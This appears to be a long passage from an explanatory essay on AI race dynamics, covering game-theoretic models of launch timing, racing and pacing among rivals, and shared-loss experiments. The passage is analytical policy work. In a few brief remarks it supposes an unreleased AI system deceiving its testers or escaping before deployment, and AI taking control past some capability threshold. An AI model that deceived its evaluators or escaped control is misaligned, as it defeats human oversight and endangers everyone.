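These limits compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the launch safer, waiting is often better than launching now, even if the risk is far below 97%. The table shows the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the initial risk is 50% and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

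| Values | 1% removed per year | 10% removed per year | 50% removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Same again, and extra years matter less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

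Discounting favours delay here because it reduces the value of living for centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The hope of a much better life favours speed, as does giving priority to the badly off, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often cannot wait.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can study it before releasing it widely. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best strategy is to finish the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Testing during the pause lets developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

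Building a system quickly and then pausing before release works only if the system is safe to keep and study. But in Gan's equation, much of the danger comes from building and having stronger systems. If an unreleased system can deceive its testers or escape, rushing to build it takes away time that researchers needed before it existed. Bostrom also warns that a pause could push work into secret military projects, become permanent, or end in a sudden jump in capabilities as developers use accumulated computing power.

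In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote its narrow calculation as general support for speed. The reply was that concern for existing people alone is not the right view all things considered, but may be part of the right view.

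Someone who cares about the survival of humanity, including future generations, has reason to wait much longer. Ordinary deaths do not end the species, so waiting threatens its survival only because something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background danger against the risk of the launch. In such a model, waiting is worthwhile until another year of research would reduce the launch risk by only about as much as the background danger adds that year. The table applies this rule to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, with Bostrom's undiscounted result for comparison.

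| Aim | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity survives | 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 17 years |
| People alive now live longest | 2.5% chance of death for each person | 19% | 9 years |

The yearly danger includes the risk from AI systems that already exist. If a pause leaves those systems in use with few safeguards, even someone who cares only about survival should accept a shorter wait and a riskier launch. Restricting those systems during the pause makes a longer wait worthwhile. All three rows are based on the assumption that a successful launch removes the danger. If the launch would only replace one danger with another, there is less reason to hurry.

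## Why rivals race, and what uncertainty about the danger does

Calculations of the best time to launch superintelligence usually assume that one decision-maker sets the speed for everyone. In practice, several companies and at least two governments set their own speeds, and the best choice for each depends on what it expects the others to do. A simple game shows why developers who fear AI may still race to build it, and how much their choice depends on their beliefs about the danger.

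### A game for two countries

Suppose two countries can each race to build very powerful AI or pause. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the technology is worth 1 more. If both race or both pause, they share control and each gets an extra 0.5 instead. The risk that everyone dies is zero if both pause, 10% if only one races, and 20% if both race.

Each payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by what a survivor has. A country that races alone can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while its pausing rival can expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The table also shows the payoffs if the two risks are 30% and 40%.

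| Risk if one races; if both race | Choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%; 20% | Pause | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 10%; 20% | Race | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30%; 40% | Pause | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 30%; 40% | Race | 1.4 | 0.9 |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1.2 each, although each would get 1.5 if they paused together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

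At the higher risks, each country does best by copying its rival. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both countries pause and one where both race. In either equilibrium, neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

The game becomes a stag hunt when racing alone carries more than a 25% risk of catastrophe, since at 25% its expected payoff, 0.75 × 2, equals the 1.5 from a joint pause. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more general rule, which compares how much worse catastrophe would be than a joint pause with how much better winning would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% makes the game a stag hunt, and at 99 times the threshold falls to 1%. In the two-country game, catastrophe is 1.5 worse than a joint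 pause and winning is 0.5 better, a ratio of three, which gives the same 25%.

The essay concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence is feasible in principle at risks that many heads of AI companies already accept. But a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to pause only if the other does, can still end in a race. If the risk is 30% with one country racing and 40% with both, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If the risks are 40% and 50%, that threshold falls to one-third. If a second racer raised the risk from 30% to 60%, pausing would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

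Making AI safer can therefore increase the total risk. Suppose a research breakthrough lowers the two risks from 30% and 40% to 10% and 20%. If the countries were already racing, the total risk falls from 40% to 20%. If both were pausing, each now gains by racing, so the total risk rises from zero to 20%. A partial reduction is most clearly useful when rivals would race anyway.

### When the two sides believe different numbers

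Each country chooses according to what it believes the risks are, whether or not it is right. Suppose one government believes they are 10% and 20%, and the other believes they are 30% and 40%. The more worried government would pause if it could rely on its rival to do the same, but it can work out that the rival will race either way. It therefore races too, and by its own estimates expects a payoff of 0.9 instead of the 1.5 from a joint pause. The less worried government would also prefer a joint pause to a race between them, but it would break an agreement to get 1.8 by racing alone, so the agreement would need enforcement.

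Two worried governments may still race. If both believe the 30% and 40% figures, but each sees a 40% chance that the other believes the lower ones, neither can be more than 60% sure that its rival will pause, which is less than the two-thirds confidence each needs to pause itself. A private warning to one government may therefore change nothing, but a demonstration that both watch together can change what each expects of the other.

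Uncertainty within one government is simpler, because the payoffs depend only on its average estimate. If it considers the lower and higher figures equally likely, it should treat the risk of racing alone as 20%, and it will race. It prefers to join a rival's pause only if it is more than 75% confident in the higher figures.

Disagreement matters more as the number of developers grows. If each of ten companies has an independent 10% chance of judging the risk low enough to race regardless of what the others do, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. The most optimistic company may then start a race that the other nine wanted to avoid.

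### The number of teams and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race in which teams gain speed by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

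If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the calculation is short:

1. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The cost is ε/n.
3. The two are equal when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

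The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It falls as μ grows, because differences in skill then matter more than the speed a team can gain by taking risks. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
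| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

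In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also plays a part. The decisiveness of the race, m, describes how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains less by cutting corners on safety when the result depends more on luck.

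Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should know each other's strength. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but sacrifice safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, open information is more dangerous than private information if decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer if it is below. So rivals are better off not knowing each other's progress only if small leads are decisive, and nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be.

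Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode fits the model, but the United States went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken beliefs about Soviet strength cannot explain the whole build-up.

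They also consider races in which the loser tests its technology too. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both become less careful. When enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, safety can be 45% lower if the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's than if only the winner's counts. For AI, this is the case in which the danger continues after one side wins the race.

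### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, which both accelerates development and raises the chance that AGI brings disaster. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

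An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose six firms are racing, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. The winner gains 1 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 4 if there is one. Even the winner can expect 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so all six would be better off if nobody built AGI. If one firm quits and the risk falls to 28%, that firm still loses 1.12 on average, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. If it stays, it has a one in six chance of winning and loses only 1.08 on average.

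Dziuda also argues, in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, that firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they join the race, so they may as well try to win. This may help explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm could ease the pressure to race, which no firm can escape alone.

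The number of firms also affects whether more resources make them safer. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources lowers the chance that AGI is disastrous, since firms spend some of them on safety, but above that number it raises the chance. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in a crowded one, although it would delay AGI in both.

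*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competing investments and finds that greater shared damage widens the conditions under which firms deploy AI at an expected loss, rather than deterring the race. The two-country game gives a more hopeful result because a country can keep the peace by pausing. If the follower faces certain doom, or a rival will launch regardless, greater danger gives nobody a reason to stop.

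*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the rush comes from competition for the prize. Its model covers the same stretch of AI development as Gan's work on pauses. Three racing companies complete it in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three to serve their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, but leaving it free to race, would lower the risk only to 54%.

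Companies may hurry because they are impatient, because others bear part of the danger they create, or because they want the prize for winning. Without the prize, the first two motives would lead a company to accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0075. At racing speed, a month would lower it by about 0.083, eleven times as much, so the prize must explain the rest of their hurry. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would devote half their computing power to research. If they would race harder or less hard than that, the prize may matter more or less.

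The models also differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan finds that companies would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But real companies keep secrets and publish late, and foreign rivals could use what they publish.

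*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing companies may wait too long rather than rush, hoping to learn from a rival's risky first attempt. This incentive disappears if the first attempt can end in extinction, since nobody would survive to learn from it.

### Experiments with a shared loss

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people cooperate to prevent a loss that would hit all of them. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design of an influential 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Each of six players received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money.

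Equal contributions would leave each player with €20 for certain. If nobody contributed, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Cooperation was therefore clearly better for the group only at the highest risk. Even then, about half the groups missed the target. When all players knew that disaster was likely, they had a reason to cooperate, but they still didn't know whether the others would.

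*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players did not always know how much their group had to contribute. Groups of ten could buy chips to prevent a loss of €15 per player. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each player in the group. In one version, the target was known to be 150 chips. In the others, it was equally likely to be any number in a range.

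The range determines how much one more €1 chip benefits its buyer. If the target lies anywhere between 100 and 200, another chip lowers the chance of the loss by about one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return. The table shows the same calculation for the other ranges.

| Chips needed | Approximate value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
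|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only where an extra chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost. But a chip was worth buying for the group as a whole in every version, since it brought the ten players €2 in total even with the widest range. The flood wall has the same problem, because a resident who pays for a row of bricks gets only a small share of the benefit.

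Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, the chip that completes a known target still prevents an average loss of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg found in 2012 that cooperation survived uncertainty about the size of the loss but collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning about where a threshold lies could increase cooperation. In groups of six, 240 people played for ten rounds, starting with $40 each. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation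 and made the loss less likely, though not reliably.

Talking also helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players got better results when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, although committed free riders ignored the messages. But promises are weaker when the threshold is uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues note that players in experiments with an uncertain threshold pledge less than they propose for the group, and then contribute less than they pledge.

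### How far the experiments apply to AI

AI developers face the kind of uncertainty under which most groups failed, because nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system could take control. If everyone knew the level, each developer would have a strong reason to stop just below it. If the level is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the first step adds only one percentage point of risk. In the two-country game, that added risk lowers each country's payoff by 0.015 compared with a joint pause, so a country gains by taking the step alone if the step increases its advantage by slightly more than that.

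The experiments also leave out the prize for winning an AI race. A player who held back money kept a few euros but did not gain control over the others, so the temptation to defect may be much stronger in AI. But cooperation may also be easier in AI, because the heads of a few companies know each other, can talk for years and would lose their own lives in an extinction, while the players were anonymous and risked pocket money. These differences make the experiments' success rates a poor forecast for AI.

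The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to carry over, because it follows from incentives as well as observed behaviour. If it does, research that precisely locates dangerous capabilities could help rivals cooperate, even if it made no system safer. But the research would have to narrow the range of possible thresholds a great deal, and rivals would have to accept the result.

### Fear of a rival's dominance

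People who want their country to race usually have a particular rival in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. They fear that the first country with AGI would gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, called a decisive strategic advantage, and that an authoritarian state could use it to rule permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this fear could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

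In the two-country game, this fear makes pausing more dangerous if the rival may race, but it does not change the best reply to a rival that pauses. Suppose living under the rival is as bad as dying, so a country that pauses alone gets nothing. At risks of 30% and 40%, it should then pause only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too, instead of 67%. A lead can reduce this pressure. In Gan's two-country model, for example, the leader could pause alone for a year without losing its lead.

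Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Besides the fear of domination, supporters point to the benefits of getting aligned AGI sooner. They also argue that researchers need more capable systems to study and could use them for alignment research. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become large.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that aligning AI would remove only one of several dangers. People could still misuse AGI, start a war to stop a rival from getting it, or gradually hand over power to it. Laws and international agreements take time, however fast AI improves. A race also weakens safety research. Tests for dangerous behaviour achieve little if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work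 with each generation of models.

They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the lead grew. These doubts weaken the case for racing, but even a modest chance of permanent rule by an enemy may still seem intolerable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of their arguments by changing the payoffs in a game, and they stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

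| Argument accepted so far | Both refrain | Race alone | Both race | Refrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change lowers only the payoff from a joint race, so racing still has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. *Partial Reductions of Catastrophic AI Risk and Cooperation Under Uncertainty* would make a stronger case if it also lowered the payoff from racing alone, since that can end in catastrophe too. In the last row, the game is a stag hunt, and racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. The paper does not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

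They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI between countries had begun, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the open release of many leading models. But they noted that the US government's AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. A rival reading that title could reasonably doubt that the United States would pause, which supports their warning that talk of a race can help start one.

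### What makes cooperation more likely

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result of such pressure on companies: all of them invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions hardly change. It cites work by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who identified five factors that make cooperation on responsible development more likely:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
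- **Shared upside:** companies gain more when all of them cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses less if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** companies expect a worse result if nobody cooperates.

The last four correspond to the four payoffs in the two-country game. To justify pausing at risks of 30% and 40%, a country needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will pause too. Shifting any one payoff by 0.1 in favour of cooperation lowers this to one half. For example, giving every country that pauses access to the benefits of AI would reduce a pausing country's exposure, and convincing evidence of danger would make a joint race look worse. If all four payoffs shifted by 0.1, pausing would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

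## When competitors restrain themselves without a treaty

In the two-country game, each side chooses once and cannot respond to the other. AI companies develop their systems over years, so each can speed up or slow down in response to its rivals. A company then has a selfish reason to hold back even without a treaty or a law, because if it races, its rivals will probably race too, and all of them will face more danger. Several company leaders said in 2026 that they would slow down if their rivals did too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when companies would profit from such restraint. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

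### Two firms that respond to each other

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible development). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety is the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that develops at speed g stays level with safety, and a firm that races at speed 1 pulls away from it at the rate 1 − g.

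The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below the level of safety. Above that level it is positive, and it stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead. This is a state hazard, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

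A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. They discount future profits at rate r, and they care about a disaster only because it would end those profits.

A firm that races always develops at full speed. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with safety both develop at speed g and face no risk. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, which is harmless because it does not move the frontier. Meanwhile, the leader decides whether to wait. If both firms are slightly ahead of safety, they pause until it catches up.

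### When racing and pacing are stable

During a race, the hazard usually rises as the firms get further ahead of safety. For a race in which the firms start level with safety, the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give the race the same value to them as the actual, changing hazard does.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g. The rival's progress cancels part of the benefit, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below this figure, both firms prefer a race, and only racing is stable.

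If a leader's rival will race regardless, racing too makes the leader's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α and doesn't change the rival's progress. The leader therefore gains from slowing down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is higher than the first threshold. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not, because a leader gains from a period of safety even though its rival uses the time to catch up. Between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

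In one of the paper's examples, g is 1/2, α is 2, β is 1 and r is 3, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives the discounted value of each firm's profits if the firms start level, as a multiple of its current profit per unit of time. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Stable behaviour |
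|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is 20 years, the firms discount profits by 15% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 2.5% and 5% a year.

In the first row, the firms race for 4% more profit, even though disaster is certain if they race forever. They accept this because they discount the distant future heavily. No threat or promise can make them pace forever, since either firm can secure a payoff of at least 0.417 by racing, whatever the other does.

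### Why one firm's slowdown is not enough

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh show this with an example where the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is level with safety but leads its rival by only 0.1. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

The value of slowing down depends on how the rival responds. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's profits are worth 0.370, compared with 0.345 from racing all along. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume racing, they are worth only 0.340, because the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing will not slow down, even though both firms know that they are heading for disaster.

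A large lead makes holding back less attractive. In the same example, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead does better to race forever than to hold back at once, even if its rival would pace after catching up. At that threshold, the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival, so it has too much to lose by letting the rival catch up. Restraint is therefore easier here when the race is close, whereas in some one-shot race models close races are the most dangerous.

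Firms can sustain pacing with a simple rule: both pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a wide range of profit functions, provided that joint pacing is worth at least as much as a joint race and the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. But under this rule, one mistaken accusation would start a permanent race.

Gan's model of three companies has no such rule. If one company cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three cut to that level.

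### Safety measures that change the incentive to race

Suppose a safety measure lowers the effective hazard in the example from 0.6 to 0.4. The firms could sustain pacing at 0.6 but not at 0.4, so the measure removes their incentive to pace. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss such measures, but their theorem implies that a measure can have this effect.

As in the two-country game, such a measure helps if the firms were already racing but can do harm if they were not. If the hazard rate is the same at any distance above safety, a race lasting one unit of time carries a 45% risk at a rate of 0.6 and a 33% risk at a rate of 0.4, while pacing carries no risk.

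Faster safety progress instead makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.65, the cutoffs fall to 0.35 and 0.7, and pacing is stable again at a hazard of 0.4. Firms that pace can now advance faster, so they gain less by racing. When the hazard depends on how far firms are past the safe level, faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to that level, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this reduction in danger never outweighs the smaller gain from racing, as long as the hazard, after any initial jump, rises no more than in proportion to distance. However, if the hazard starts at zero and rises linearly, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

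The distinction matters for choosing between partial reductions. A better emergency shutdown mainly lowers the hazard of being ahead of safety, because it makes an unsafe system less likely to cause a disaster. An alignment method that works on more capable systems raises the level that firms can reach safely. Many measures will do some of both, and nobody knows where the real cutoffs lie. A government could also weaken the incentive by taxing or sharing the gains from being ahead. Lowering α from 2 to 1.7 reduces the lower cutoff to 0.35, the same as with faster safety progress.

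In Gan's model, companies respond to safety improvements by racing faster, which cancels only part of the benefit. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain. Less productive safety research also speeds up the race, because a month of delay then reduces the risk by less.

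The two models differ because each company in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot respond to the others. The companies therefore have no mutual restraint to lose, so a safety improvement can only speed up an existing race. The larger danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model arises only if firms are already pacing, or would have started to without the safety improvement.

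### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, but AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the model. The model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L during the lag L before its rival can respond. If the rival then races too, both develop at the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster occurs. A longer lag increases both the lead and the temptation to cheat.

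The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium in the same example, with a constant hazard above the level of safety.

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | If one unit is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 21 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 3.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 7.0 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 12 years |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any |

The pattern across hazard levels is more informative than the years in the last column, which are not forecasts. If everything in the model happened ten times as fast, the 21 months would shrink to about nine weeks. A measure that lowers the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves pacing possible when firms can see everything, but secrecy can then destroy it much more easily. At hazards of 1.0 or more, a firm does not benefit from racing in secret even if nobody ever finds out, because the danger to its own profits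 is too great.

Secrecy and racing can also reinforce each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race is likely to promote secrecy. In this model, secrecy would make it harder to return to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

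They also assume that an internal model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If the model could escape or do damage before deployment, secret racing would be less profitable for a firm that understood the danger, because it would face the risk before earning any revenue. But its rival would be exposed to that risk without knowing it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that choose only when to stop and can never restart. Each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, a race that never ends can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time before its rival follows. If news travels fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still go too far, since each would rather stop second, but the average overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

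The result changes if each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. At high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will probably do so. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because the rival will find out sooner, but it also gives a firm less to lose by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. At intermediate trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it.

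### How much risk remains

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every equilibrium, including those that rely on complicated threats and rewards. They start from what a firm can guarantee itself by pausing. Its rival then controls the frontier, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too, so the rival has reason to limit the danger. If an equilibrium carried too much risk, the firms would earn less than they could guarantee themselves, and at least one would do better by pausing.

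This limit holds only if safety advances at more than half the top speed and firms discount profits at a rate above α. It can be lower than the risk of an all-out race only when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, because at or below that cutoff such a race is itself an equilibrium.

Restraint may also come too late. If tied firms are far ahead of safety, they give up growth by pausing and still face the hazard while they wait. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.6, they pause only if safety would catch up within 0.04 units of time, or about nine months if a unit is 20 years. With a hazard of 0.9, they would wait up to about two and a half years. Beyond those limits they race forever, so it is easier to begin pacing before the frontier becomes dangerous.

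The most profitable form of cooperation is not always safe. In part of the middle region, firms that are patient enough can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This arrangement is stable, but it carries the frontier past the level of safety at least some of the time.

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that observe each other perfectly can still run a large risk of disaster before they stop. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, two firms compete for market share while the hazard rises exponentially from 0.2. Both may continue until it reaches 0.8, and by then the chance that a disaster has already happened is 78%. A firm whose rival had never advanced would stop when that chance reached 44%.

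### More firms, disputed dangers and costly safety

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has only two firms. More competitors would probably make restraint harder, since each firm would have to watch all the others and trust them to respond. In Gan's model, two companies devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk. With three companies, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. But having more competitors need not prevent restraint. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a limit on how far firms will go extends to more than two firms when everyone can see who has stopped.

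The possibility of new entrants would also push existing firms towards racing. A newcomer developing at full speed would eventually catch firms that pace themselves at speed g, but would never catch firms that are already ahead and racing. Pacing would therefore expose the existing firms to new competition. Once a newcomer caught up, it would also have to join in the restraint.

The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard and exactly where the safe level is. If one believes that the effective hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.6, the first prefers a joint race and pacing fails. They might also disagree about whether a new model is still within the safe level, so that one firm's pacing looks to the other like cheating. Barrett (2012) finds in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that uncertainty about a threshold typically makes coordination between countries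 collapse, as it did in the experiments with a shared loss. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can restrain themselves even without a sharp threshold, because they respond to each other over time, but they need to agree about the danger.

The analysis also assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend. In reality, someone has to pay for that progress, and each firm has a reason to let the other do it. Safety also competes with speed for resources, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If such pressures reduced g from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and firms facing a constant hazard of 0.6 could no longer sustain pacing. Public funding for safety research could therefore make restraint more profitable as well as making systems safer.

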